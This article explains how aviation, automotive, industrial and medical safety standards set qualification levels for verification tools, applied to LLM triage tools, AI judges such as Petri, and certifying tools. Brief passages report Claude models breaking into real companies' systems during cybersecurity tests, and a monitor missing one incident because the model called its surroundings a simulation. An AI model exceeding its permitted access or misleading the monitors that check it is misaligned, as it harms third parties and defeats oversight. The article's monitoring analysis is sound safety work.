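# Tool qualification for AI-based tools used in safety verification

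## What is tool qualification, and which AI tools raise the question?

Tool qualification is the process by which a project shows that it can rely on a software tool for one stated use in safety-related work. The practice is most developed in aviation, where engineers follow DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, and its companion document on tools, DO-330. Carmakers have a counterpart in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. These standards call for many checks on a product. People once did most of these checks by hand, but programs now do much of the checking. When nobody reviews a program's results, the product's safety depends on that program, even though it is not part of the product.

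Some of these programs now contain models trained on data. Large language models (LLMs) sort bug reports, score the behaviour of AI systems under test and review written safety arguments. A person or a conventional test would otherwise do this work, so the old question of what evidence shows that a tool works also applies to these models.

### Two ways for a tool to do harm

A test-coverage analyser is a good first example because it looks harmless. Developers of airborne software test it against its requirements, then must measure how much of the code those tests exercised. The simplest measure requires every statement to have run at least once. Decision coverage also requires every decision to have come out both true and false. The most critical software also needs modified condition/decision coverage, in which the tests must show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome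 on its own. Checking this by hand is slow, so engineers use an analyser, which typically inserts probes into the source code and records which of them the tests reach.

A tool error can either leave an existing fault in the product undetected or introduce a new one. *ISO 26262 – Tool Chain Analysis Reduces Tool Qualification Costs*, by Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues, illustrates the first kind with a coverage analyser that wrongly reports full coverage for a module in which one branch never ran. The error doesn't change the product, but the developers stop writing tests for that module, so any fault in the branch remains. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, can introduce a new fault by producing instructions that behave differently from the source code.

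A fault that a tool injects into the product still has to get past every later check. In a car-industry example from Slotosch and colleagues, tests that compare the product's outputs with reference values would very probably reveal faulty machine code. The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the two bodies that publish the aviation standards, gives the same reason in *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) for why aerospace projects typically do not qualify their compilers. A missed fault, however, has already passed the check that was there to catch it. Missing faults is the only direct way a tool that only verifies can do harm, because its output never becomes part of the product and so can't inject faults into it.

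Such errors occur in practice. In *Software Verification Tools Assessment Study*, done for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Santhanam, Chilenski and colleagues (2007) ran a prototype suite of roughly 150 tests on three commercial coverage analysers and found anomalies in all three. One analyser wrongly reported coverage as attained in 13 tests, four of them in areas with already documented limitations. Another did so in 15 tests, and the third in 19 tests at the most demanding level alone. The team chose tests where experience suggested errors were likely, so these counts are not error rates for ordinary code.

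Part of the trouble was unclear definitions. In Ada, a programming language common in avionics, a procedure can end with an implicit return. Whether a single test covers the procedure completely depends on whether that return counts as a statement, which DO-178B, the 1992 standard then in force, did not specify. Santhanam and colleagues list ten such ambiguities. Two analysers can therefore disagree without either having a bug, and a project has to define "covered" before it can test whether a tool reports it correctly. The same problem is worse when the tool's job is to report that a conversation is "unsafe".

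### Verification credit

Qualifying a tool gives a project verification credit, which is permission to count the tool's output as a required check instead of doing the check another way. Aviation documents use the term "certification credit", and DO-178C ties it to the use of a tool "within the context of a specific airborne system".

Under DO-178C, a project must qualify a tool if the tool eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. Qualification is not needed if the project does not use the tool to show compliance, or if someone verifies the output independently. For a tool that might miss errors, the Forum for Aeronautical Software adds that the independent verification must confirm the activity the tool took over. The verifier must therefore check where the tool found no errors, not just recheck the errors it found.

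Credit is also narrow. Pothon's *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (2013) gives the example of a code checker that compares source code with a project's coding rules. Qualifying it earns credit only for the objective that the source code conforms to those rules, so a clean result does not justify skipping any tests. Under DO-178B, qualification should give at least as much confidence as the process the tool replaces. Pothon reports that the committee behind DO-330 wanted to encourage the use of tools, not deter it, because tools are potentially more reliable than people at certain kinds of analysis.

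According to Pothon, a project qualifies a tool only for a specific system whose certification plan declares the intention to use it, so a company cannot buy a qualified tool and do no further work. Earlier evidence can reduce that work, but the user of the tool remains responsible for it. The user identifies the need for qualification, justifies the credit claimed, states what the tool must do in the tool operational requirements, checks that it does so in the environment where it will run, and deals with the certification authority. A vendor may supply a package of evidence, but the vendor does not know what the user will stop checking. By the same reasoning, accuracy figures published by the developer of a language model can support a qualification but cannot replace one. How much evidence the user needs depends on a level that the standard assigns to the tool.

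### Learned tools

A learned tool is one whose output depends on a model trained on data, such as a classifier or an LLM. A coverage analyser follows written rules that others can read, but a learned tool may have no written rule that explains why it passed one transcript and flagged another.

Engineers sometimes respond by freezing everything so that the same input always gives the same output. That helps with record-keeping, but Tan (2026) points out in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* that repeatability is not validation. A repeatable tool can still pass the same dangerous transcript every time. Tan makes a similar point about human sign-off, which gives a result authority without establishing that it is correct.

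*Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026), a paper for the SAE World Congress, an automotive engineering conference, is the broadest recent treatment of LLMs in the engineering of safety-critical systems. It covers uses across the whole engineering lifecycle. Its IAO taxonomy classifies them by the impact of using the model, the model's autonomy, and the observability of the artefacts it produces. Observability matters most for verification. Others can read, compile and test code that an LLM writes, but when an LLM examines something and raises no concern, a reviewer has very little to inspect.

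Thomas and Wagner conclude that LLMs can bring substantial benefits but are a significant source of development risk without safeguards. They warn about both over-reliance and unwarranted rejection. Unwarranted rejection deserves more weight than it usually gets in discussions of safety, because a team that refuses all automated help and can read only a small sample of its test results may well find fewer problems than a team with an imperfect tool.

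Learned tools used in verification fall into three kinds, according to what people do with the output.

**Triage tools** decide which findings, alarms or transcripts a person will look at. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, studied the triage of bug alarms at Tencent, the Chinese internet company. Tencent checks its advertising software with a static analyser, a program that looks for bugs in code without executing it. Developers inspect every alarm, and a different reviewer re-examines the ones they dismiss. Of the 433 alarms in the study, 105 were real bugs. Du and colleagues gave LLMs the alarms and the relevant code, and had them decide which alarms were false. The manual inspection this could replace takes 10 to 20 minutes per alarm, so one pass through the 328 false alarms takes about 55 to 109 hours.

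The dangerous error here is dismissing a real bug. Tencent's second round of review exists to prevent this, and a tool allowed to close alarms would remove both rounds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) reports a trial on 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, 40 of which were confirmed bugs. Letting the LLM decide led to missed bugs with every model tested.

Developers of AI systems also use triage, on a far larger scale. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that some of them had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. For speed, the scan relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent does the searching, and it missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found that set, which contained a fourth incident, in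 August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. A verification plan cannot rely on other work to reveal such misses.

Anthropic then expanded the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first-stage scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts on for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. This is somewhat reassuring, but four cases are a small test. A scan with an independent 50 per cent chance of detecting each incident would still find all four about one time in sixteen.

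Tencent was checking conventional software and Anthropic was checking an AI system, but both projects need the same thing from the tool. It decides that no further checking is needed where a person used to check, or would have had to, and the project needs grounds for believing that this decision is good enough.

**AI judges** are models that score or label the output or behaviour of another system. Petri, an open-source testing toolbox that Anthropic released in October 2025, contains one. A researcher describes a behaviour to test in plain language. An "auditor" model then holds a conversation with the model under test in a simulated setting, and a judge model scores the finished transcript on several safety-relevant dimensions. Petri can test for tendencies such as deception, sycophancy and cooperation with harmful requests. The judge replaces a person who would read and rate each conversation.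 Its most dangerous error is to give a reassuring score to a conversation in which the tested model behaved badly, because such scores make the model look safer than it is. Anthropic has made Petri part of its alignment assessment for every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Petri's judge is also a triage tool when it picks out the most concerning transcripts for human review. Because the same program can be more than one kind of tool, qualification applies to a particular use of it.

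The system under test can mislead a judge because it writes the text that the judge reads. Coverage analysers do not have this weakness. Anthropic checked whether several of its monitors would have caught the 2026 incidents. One group, which read a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the incident that most concerned the company. The tested model had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, and the monitors accepted the description.

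**Certifying tools** go furthest, because their output is itself a verdict that a system or a safety argument is acceptable. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes the nearest published example, a method for reviewing assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its purpose. The method works on cases written in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of diagramming such arguments. It turns review criteria into formal rules and uses them to build prompts that take an LLM through the review step by step. The output is a list of possible problems with suggested fixes, which falls short of a verdict.

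A tool that lists flaws in a safety argument has a modest role when it supports a human reviewer. It becomes a certifying tool when a project treats an empty list as approval and drops the human review. The main danger is then that the tool accepts a flawed argument, for instance one containing a claim whose evidence does not bear on it. An error by a triage tool loses one alarm or one transcript, but an error by a certifying tool can lead to the approval of a whole system at a point where few other checks remain.

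### Misses and false alarms

Two error rates describe how any of these tools can go wrong. The miss rate is the share of unsafe cases that the tool passes as safe, and sensitivity is one minus the miss rate. The false alarm rate is the share of safe cases that the tool flags as unsafe, and specificity is one minus the false alarm rate. The more familiar term "false positive" is ambiguous in this field. Santhanam and colleagues use it for coverage wrongly reported as attained, which is a miss, while Du and colleagues use it for an alarm about harmless code.

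A hypothetical example illustrates the two rates. A developer runs safety tests on an AI system and collects 20,000 transcripts. The test plan originally had people read all of them, but an AI tool now reads them instead. It flags 500 for human review and closes the other 19,500, which no person reads. Suppose 100 of the 20,000 transcripts contain unsafe behaviour and the tool flags 80 of them.

| | Passed to reviewers | Closed unread | Total |
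|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Truly safe | 420 | 19,480 | 19,900 |
| Total | 500 | 19,500 | 20,000 |

The miss rate is 20 out of 100, or 20 per cent. The false alarm rate is 420 out of 19,900, or about 2 per cent. Overall, the tool judges 97.8 per cent of the transcripts correctly. A tool that closed every transcript would be correct on 99.5 per cent of them, but its miss rate would be 100 per cent. Overall accuracy is therefore almost useless as a measure of safety when unsafe cases are rare.

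The 420 false alarms take up reviewers' time but do no lasting damage, because a reviewer reads each one and dismisses it. The project needs verification credit only for the 19,500 unflagged transcripts, which people no longer read, because reviewers still check the 500 flagged ones. Nothing alerts the reviewers to the 20 unsafe transcripts among the 19,500. They can calculate from the flagged transcripts that 16 per cent of flags are genuine, but they cannot calculate the miss rate, because every miss is among the transcripts nobody reads.

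## How do safety standards decide how strictly a tool must be qualified?

Safety standards sort the uses of tools into levels and require more evidence at stricter levels. Because the level depends on how a tool is used, the same tool can receive different levels on different projects. None of the three engineering schemes below has a separate category for tools that contain trained models.

### Aviation: what the tool's output replaces

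In aviation, DO-178C gives the rules for choosing a tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. DO-330 lists the objectives a project must meet at that level. According to Pothon, other industries can also use DO-330 if each writes its own rules for assigning levels.

The level depends partly on how critical the software is. Software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure is level A, and levels B, C and D correspond to hazardous, major and minor failures. The level also depends on what a tool error could do, for which DO-178C has three criteria. Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, gives them in substance as follows:

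- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- **Criterion 2:** the tool automates a verification process and could fail to detect an error, and the project also uses its output to justify dropping or reducing some other verification process, or a development process that could affect the airborne software.
- **Criterion 3:** the tool could fail to detect an error within its intended use, and criterion 2 does not apply.

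| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) contains the same assignments. In this circular, the US regulator accepts DO-178C and DO-330 as one way, but not the only way, to show compliance.

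The typical criterion 1 tool is an automatic code generator, which turns a design model into source code. Many of its errors are harmless. Pothon points out that a crash produces no software and that a compiler will reject malformed code. The dangerous error is well-formed code that departs from the model in a way that no later step detects. A verification tool cannot insert a fault in this way, which helps explain why such tools never need a level stricter than TQL-4.

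### When a clean result replaces a second check

DO-178B had a single category for verification tools, which DO-178C split into criteria 2 and 3 according to the credit the project claims. Suppose a static analyser searches source code for possible divisions by zero, and its report replaces a manual review for that error. If the project still runs all its tests, the analyser falls under criterion 3. If the project also argues that a clean report makes certain tests with extreme inputs unnecessary, the same analyser, with the same settings and report, falls under criterion 2.

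According to Pothon, criterion 2 is treated more strictly because DO-178C requires several successive verification filters, so that a later one can catch an error that an earlier one misses. A project that claims criterion 2 credit removes one of these filters, on the grounds that the tool already catches any error the filter would find. If the analyser misses a division by zero, testing could still reveal it under criterion 3, but under criterion 2 the test that might have revealed it has been removed.

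The extra rigour applies only at levels A and B. At levels C and D, a project may drop tests based on an analyser's report and still qualify the analyser at TQL-5. Under the FAA circular, a verification tool qualified under DO-178B can keep its old qualification process if the new rules require TQL-5, but the user should requalify it under DO-330 if they require TQL-4.

Some projects cannot reach TQL-4, often because a vendor does not supply its development records. Pothon says such a project can qualify the tool at TQL-5 and give up the wider credit, or start at TQL-5, keep the later tests and record their results. If the tests never reveal an error, the project may propose dropping them and use the record as part of its case for TQL-4. However, the record is good evidence only if the later tests were thorough enough to reveal errors.

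A third option is to run two analysers with different designs, each qualified at TQL-5, instead of one at TQL-4. Pothon defends this if the project can show that the two are unlikely to make the same error. This remains a personal view, because the Forum for Aeronautical Software could not agree on the question and ruled it outside its scope.

### What TQL-5, TQL-4 and TQL-1 require

At TQL-5, the project must show that the tool meets its tool operational requirements under normal operating conditions. The project doesn't need information from the developer about how the tool works internally.

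Most of what DO-330 requires at TQL-5 comes from one of its eleven tables of objectives, which covers the use of the tool and contains seven objectives. Three cover the need for qualification, the operational requirements and the tool's installation. The other four concern verification and validation, which Pothon distinguishes. Verification includes testing the installed tool against its written requirements. Validation means checking whether those requirements are complete and relevant to the credit claimed, and whether the tool meets the project's needs, including unwritten ones. For example, an analyser might pass every test of a requirement to check integer divisions, yet fail validation because the project's code also divides floating-point numbers.

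At TQL-5, the project must also identify and archive the items under configuration control, and its quality assurance staff must confirm that the work followed the approved plans. The project must also analyse the tool's known problems. This can be difficult when the vendor provides no data, but the committee behind DO-330 kept the objective because a known limitation may reduce the credit the project can claim.

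At TQL-4, the tool requirements must describe every function in the tool and give some detail of its architecture, whereas operational requirements need to cover only the functions that the user relies on. The project must then verify that the tool complies with those tool requirements. A model trained on data has no such list of functions, which makes every level stricter than TQL-5 difficult for learned tools.

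*FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020), a topic paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, notes that the standard calls for a Tool Qualification Plan for TQL-1 to TQL-4 but not for TQL-5. The Forum also confirms that, for those four levels, the qualification requirement extends to programs that developers use to build or verify the tool, if nobody verifies the programs' output. A program that could insert an error into the tool must be qualified at the same level as the tool, and one that could only miss an error must be qualified at TQL-5.

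At TQL-1, developers treat the tool much as they would airborne software. They verify the results of planning, specification, design, coding and integration. They also test the tool and analyse how fully the tests cover its requirements and code structure. The tool may rely on outside components, such as routines for managing files or allocating memory. At TQL-1 and TQL-2, reviewers must confirm that the design correctly identifies these components and their interfaces. At TQL-1, the tests must also exercise every function of these components that the tool uses. Pothon describes the effort of qualifying a code generator as similar to that for the airborne software.

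### Cars: whether a later step would catch the error

ISO 26262 covers tools in clause 11 of its eighth part. The tool confidence level (TCL) follows from two judgements about a particular use. Tool impact (TI) is TI1 if a malfunction could neither introduce an error into the product nor fail to detect one, and TI2 if it could do either. Tool error detection (TD) expresses how confident the project is that the surrounding process would prevent or detect the tool's error. High confidence gives TD1, medium confidence TD2 and anything less TD3. itemis' *Tool Qualification*, a page from a software company, sets out how they combine:

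| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A TCL1 tool needs no qualification, while TCL2 and TCL3 tools do. Siemens, which sells engineering software, describes TCL3 as a low level of confidence, so TCL3 tools need the most qualification work. In aviation, by contrast, the lowest number is the strictest.

The classification holds only for a defined setting. Bagnara's *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* lists what the user defines first, including the tool's configuration, use case and environment, and the most demanding safety level of the products concerned. A TCL1 classification does not mean that a tool is good. Semiconductor Engineering's *For SoC ISO 26262 Compliance, Should All EDA Tools Be TCL1?* concludes that chip-design tools need not all be TCL1. A project needs high confidence in its development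 flow as a whole, and it may use a TCL2 or TCL3 tool if it qualifies that tool.

The severity of the hazard enters later than it does in aviation. ISO 26262 grades products by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding. The ASIL leaves the TCL unchanged, but it affects which of four qualification methods the standard favours. TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, reproduces the recommendations for TCL3:

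| Method | ASIL A and B | ASIL C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | Highly recommended | Recommended |
| Evaluation of the tool's development process | Highly recommended | Recommended |
| Validation of the tool | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Development in accordance with a safety standard | Recommended | Highly recommended |

The same four methods can be used to qualify TCL2 tools, but a separate table lists which are preferred. Validation resembles the requirements-based testing of TQL-5. For the last method, the standard states that no safety standard fully fits tool development, so developers select the relevant requirements.

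There is good reason to give a history of successful use less weight at ASIL C and D, because demonstrating high reliability this way takes a very long period without failures. EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, gives the probability that safety software in service fails at least once within *t* hours as 1 − e^(−t/m), where *m* is the mean time between failures in hours. Concluding with 95 per cent confidence that *m* is at least 1 million hours requires about 3 million hours of operation without a failure, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. For 99 per cent confidence, it requires about 4.6 million hours.

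That calculation assumes someone notices every failure. Users of a verification tool may not, because a missed fault looks the same as a clean result. They could record years of apparently successful use while the tool missed the same kind of fault on every project.

### Industrial equipment: what kind of output the tool produces

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety systems built from electrical, electronic and software components. ISO 26262 is its adaptation for road vehicles, as *Software Tool Qualification According to ISO 26262* (2011) explains. The second edition of IEC 61508 has the simplest scheme of the three, and EL-Sayed gives examples for each class:

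- **T1:** the tool's output cannot contribute, directly or indirectly, to the executable code. Text editors and configuration control tools belong here.
- **T2:** the tool supports testing or verification, so its errors can leave defects hidden but cannot create them in the software. The examples include coverage analysers and static analysers.
- **T3:** the tool's output can contribute to the executable code. An optimising compiler is the standard example.

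A project must justify its choice of tools. According to AbsInt, which makes analysis tools, T2 and T3 tools also need a specification that defines their behaviour and any limits on their use. For T3 tools, the project must also provide evidence, from earlier use or from validation, that the tool meets its specification. A static analyser, as a T2 tool, therefore needs a specification, but the project has no explicit duty to show that the analyser meets it. This is less demanding than TQL-5, which always includes tests against the operational requirements.

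EL-Sayed, who works for the certification company UL Solutions, finds two gaps in the scheme. First, the requirements for T2 and T3 tools do not get stricter as the safety integrity level (SIL) rises. The SIL is the standard's four-step scale for how dependable a safety function must be. Second, the standard does not require an analysis of the risks a tool introduces. For example, a requirements management tool fits the description of a T1 tool, so the project does not have to address its errors, even if an error such as a lost safety requirement would affect the product.

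A draft third edition, as EL-Sayed presented it in November 2024, would address both gaps. It combines the tool's impact class with a four-step rating of its effect on functional safety and a three-step rating of error detection to set a required level from 1 to 4, or none. In a use with the highest safety rating, a tool that can only miss errors would need level 1 if the project detects tool errors directly on the tool's input or output, level 2 if it detects them on data derived from these, and level 3 if it does neither. A tool that generates code would need levels 1, 3 and 4 in the same three situations. Level 4 is the only level at which the draft highly recommends evidence about the tool's architecture and module tests with measured coverage.

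### Medicine: influence and consequence

Medical regulators face a related problem when a company offers a model's output as evidence. ASME V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers on the credibility of computational models for medical devices, was written for physics-based models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) borrowed the standard's main concepts for *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance on AI models that produce information about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs.

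The guidance estimates model risk from two ratings, model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is the weight given to the model's output relative to other evidence on the same question. Decision consequence is the significance of the harm a wrong decision could cause, judged by its severity and probability. A company rates the two independently, and a higher rating on either raises the model risk.

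The FDA illustrates the method with two hypothetical drugs. The first can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants, who could then go home. Model risk is high because both influence and consequence are high. The model's output would be the only basis for deciding who goes home, and a participant wrongly classified as low-risk could have the reaction far from proper treatment.

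The second drug comes in vials, and an AI system checks the fill level of every vial from images. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. However, the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample from each batch, so the AI system's influence is low and the model risk is medium.

The FDA bases the amount of information it requests on model risk, but it does not tie each risk rating to a fixed list of objectives like those in DO-330. It may request only minimal information for some low-risk models. For a high-risk model, it may request full details of the model and its data, training and evaluation, and the company should set stricter criteria for acceptable performance. The agency encourages companies to discuss the risk rating and the planned evidence with it early.

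The guidance is not binding and appears to still be a draft. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Draft Guidance on AI in Drug Development Explained* (2026), a consultancy's guide updated on 22 October 2026, treats it as one. Bilodeau's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026) reported in July that turnover among senior officials had made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain. The FDA (2026) continued work on the underlying idea in an August discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which has a similar pair of ratings. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes one as the degree and independence of the device's activity and the other as the consequences of relying on an incorrect output. The comment period for the paper closed on 19 October.

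### One static analyser under the three engineering schemes

Two uses of the analyser that searches for divisions by zero show how far the engineering schemes diverge. In both, its report replaces a manual review and nobody verifies the report. In the first, the project keeps all its later tests and has good grounds for high confidence that they would expose a division by zero. In the second, the project drops those tests on the strength of a clean report, and no other step would reveal a division by zero.

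| Scheme | Later tests remain | Clean report also replaces tests |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, level A or B | Criterion 3: TQL-5 | Criterion 2: TQL-4 |
| DO-178C, level C or D | Criterion 3: TQL-5 | Criterion 2: TQL-5 |
| ISO 26262 | TI2 and TD1: TCL1, no qualification | TI2 and TD3: TCL3 |
| IEC 61508, second edition | T2 | T2 |

With all the tests, the car project can use the analyser without qualifying it, but the aircraft project must still qualify it at TQL-5 because it has stopped doing the manual review. Without the tests, the car project goes from needing no qualification to the highest level on its scale, while the aircraft project moves up by one level at most. The analyser's class under IEC 61508 stays the same because it depends only on the kind of output.

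The aviation level depends on what the tool replaces and how critical the software is, while the automotive level also depends on whether anyone would catch the tool's errors later. The automotive approach concentrates effort where no later check exists. Its weakness is that the detection rating depends on the project's opinion of its own later tests, and a favourable opinion means less work for the project. The aviation criteria are easier to audit because the certification plan must state the credit the project claims.

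The two approaches are more similar than the table suggests. Criterion 2 partly accounts for later detection, because it applies when a project removes a later check. An appendix to DO-330 also discusses lowering a TQL based on how significant the credit is and how likely other activities are to detect the same errors. The project must work closely with the certification authority to agree on any reduction and must record it in its plan. DO-178B had a similar provision that was difficult to apply, and Pothon was unsure whether the new version would work any better. In the FDA's scheme, influence resembles the automotive detection rating, since a second source of evidence can lower both. Consequence resembles the aviation software level.

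None of the three engineering schemes sets a maximum miss rate for any level. The level determines the kind and depth of evidence required, and the user specifies in the tool operational requirements how well the tool must perform. If those requirements don't include a miss rate, the tests against them need not measure one, even if a miss is the tool's only dangerous error.

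## What level does an AI-based tool receive?

A project classifies an AI-based tool like any other, by how it uses the tool and what effect a tool error would have. AI tools used only for verification mostly receive TQL-5, the least demanding level, under the aviation criteria, but often receive TCL3, the most demanding, under ISO 26262.

Both schemes apply directly when the tool checks software for an aircraft or a car. They do not bind a developer that tests a general-purpose chatbot, so the levels below for the 20,000 transcripts assume that the developer adopts the rules voluntarily.

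### Three tools, step by step

The triage tool automates a required process, and nobody checks the 19,500 transcripts it closes, so by aviation standards it needs qualification. Its labels never become part of the AI system, which rules out criterion 1. If the developer keeps the rest of the test plan, criterion 3 applies and the tool needs TQL-5, no matter how critical the system is.

Suppose the plan also includes two weeks of red-teaming, in which experts try to provoke unsafe behaviour, and the developer cancels it because the tool flagged so few transcripts. The tool's result then replaces a second check, so criterion 2 applies. The level rises to TQL-4 if the system corresponds to software level A or B and stays at TQL-5 for C or D.

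Under ISO 26262, the triage tool is TI2 because it can fail to detect an error. If red-teaming would very probably expose whatever the tool missed, error detection is TD1 and the tool is TCL1, which requires no qualification. If no later step would expose it, error detection is TD3 and the tool is TCL3. TD1 would be hard to defend here because the tool missed 20 unsafe transcripts out of 20,000, or one in a thousand, and a red team that holds a few hundred conversations could easily never see that behaviour.

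The same classification applies to an AI judge that replaces human ratings. It needs TQL-5 if the developer drops only the ratings, and criterion 2 applies if a good score also justifies dropping another check. Developers also use AI judges to train models, rewarding the responses that a judge rates highly. A judge that rates smooth evasion as honesty will then teach the model to evade. Its errors enter the product, as a code generator's can, so criterion 1 is the closer fit, with levels from TQL-4 up to TQL-1. The developer could avoid qualifying the judge by verifying the trained model afterwards, as aerospace projects do with compiled code, but that verification can't rely on the same judge.

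*Tool qualification for high risk AI applications*, a page by Validas, which sells qualification services, applies the automotive steps to the tools used to build AI systems. Training tools often receive TCL1, because later verification would catch a badly trained model. Verification tools typically need TCL3, because their errors can hide defects in the model. The low rating for training tools therefore depends on the verification tools being reliable.

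One example of a certifying tool is an LLM that reviews an assurance case for a project that treats an empty list of flaws as approval. If the tool only automates that one review, criterion 3 applies and TQL-5 is enough. In practice, approval usually also ends verification. If the team would otherwise have run more tests, the verdict replaces those tests too, so criterion 2 applies and the tool needs TQL-4 at levels A and B. This is the strictest level the aviation scheme has for a tool that only verifies, so a tool that approves a whole system gets the same level as a static analyser that lets a project skip a few tests. The automotive scheme separates the two somewhat better. Few checks remain after approval that could expose the certifying tool's error, so it is rated TD3 and TCL3, whereas later tests might still catch an error the analyser missed.

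| Use of the tool | Aviation | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|
| Triage tool or judge replaces human reading; all other checks remain | Criterion 3: TQL-5 | TI2; TCL1 to TCL3, depending on later checks |
| Its clean result also replaces the only later check | Criterion 2: TQL-4 at levels A and B, TQL-5 at C and D | TI2, TD3: TCL3 |
| Judge's scores train the product, and nobody verifies the result | Criterion 1: TQL-1 to TQL-4 | TI2, TD3: TCL3 |
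| Certifying tool's approval ends verification | Criterion 2: TQL-4 at levels A and B, TQL-5 at C and D | TI2, TD3: TCL3 |

### How the level changes with what people read

The developer can also change the level by changing how many transcripts people read. Suppose no later check would expose a miss, and the developer drops only human reading.

If reviewers read all 20,000 transcripts and judge each one themselves, they verify all of the tool's output. The aviation rules then require no qualification, and under ISO 26262 the tool is TD1 and TCL1. The tool can still put the worst transcripts at the front of the queue, but it saves the developer no reading time, and reading every transcript at five minutes each takes about 1,670 hours. Validas warns against treating TCL1 as the best result because people must then check what the tool produces, which can cost more than qualifying it.

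If reviewers read only the 500 flagged transcripts, the work takes about 42 hours. They check none of the transcripts the tool closes, so the tool needs TQL-5 or TCL3.

The intermediate arrangement is harder to classify. Suppose reviewers read the 500 flagged transcripts and a random 1,000 of the 19,500 closed ones, and always recognise unsafe behaviour. Each of the 20 missed transcripts has about a 5 per cent chance of being in the sample, and the chance that the sample contains at least one is about 65 per cent. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to discover that the tool misses unsafe transcripts, although it is unlikely to catch any particular one.

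In aviation, the tool still needs TQL-5 despite the sample, because nobody has verified the other 18,500 closed transcripts. ISO 26262 is more flexible because its detection rating has degrees. A developer that promises to reread every closed transcript after finding a single miss might argue for TD2. The standard gives no percentages for "high" or "medium" confidence, so an assessor has to decide whether 65 per cent is enough. A sample of about 2,700 would raise the figure to 95 per cent. However, both percentages depend on the number of misses, which the developer doesn't know beforehand. If the tool had missed only two transcripts, the sample of 1,000 would have about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

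| What people read | Aviation | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|
| All 20,000, with an independent judgement on each | No qualification | TI2, TD1: TCL1 |
| The 500 flagged and a random sample of the closed ones | Criterion 3: TQL-5 | TI2, TD2 or TD3: TCL2 or TCL3 |
| Only the 500 flagged | Criterion 3: TQL-5 | TI2, TD3: TCL3 |

The FDA's draft guidance gives more weight to sampling, which lowered the model risk in its drug vial example. Sampling suits the vials better than it suits a judge's verdicts, because a fault in a filling machine is likely to affect many vials in a batch, while a judge's misses may be scattered and rare.

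### Rules for AI-based tools

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) gives the clearest official position on AI-based tools. In a paper for the September 2026 meeting of the directors general of civil aviation of Asia and the Pacific, it recommended a "domain-specific, risk-based filter" for AI-based tools that approved organisations use. Under this filter, a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If an organisation relies on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

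This is close to the test in DO-178C, but it also applies beyond airborne software. EASA's examples of likely early uses of AI include tools that find patterns in large data sets or prioritise safety information, which is triage. The word "fully" also rules out checking only a sample, since most outputs would remain unverified. EASA adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, so a nominal reviewer would not remove the need for qualification either.

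The paper has no legal force. EASA offered it as a contribution to international discussion and gave no table for turning risk into a level. In November 2025, EASA published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported a three-month consultation and a second proposal, due in 2026, to apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. The first proposal had not been adopted when EASA wrote its September paper.

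EASA also develops guidance through a series of concept papers. It published Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The new issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which a human user may be remote or absent. On 5 December, EASA's download page still had only the proposed version. EASA is working on tools separately. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, list "AI-based tools" alongside the rulemaking and Issue 03 in a phase that runs from 2024 to 2027.

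Outside aviation, the most directly relevant text is also a draft, the planned ISO/IEC TS 22440 series. It follows a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted without changes as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The scope of TR 5469 includes AI that engineers use to design and develop safety functions. The new series covers the same subject, but according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will contain requirements for AI used to "design, develop and verify" these functions. The addition of "verify" clearly brings triage tools and judges into scope.

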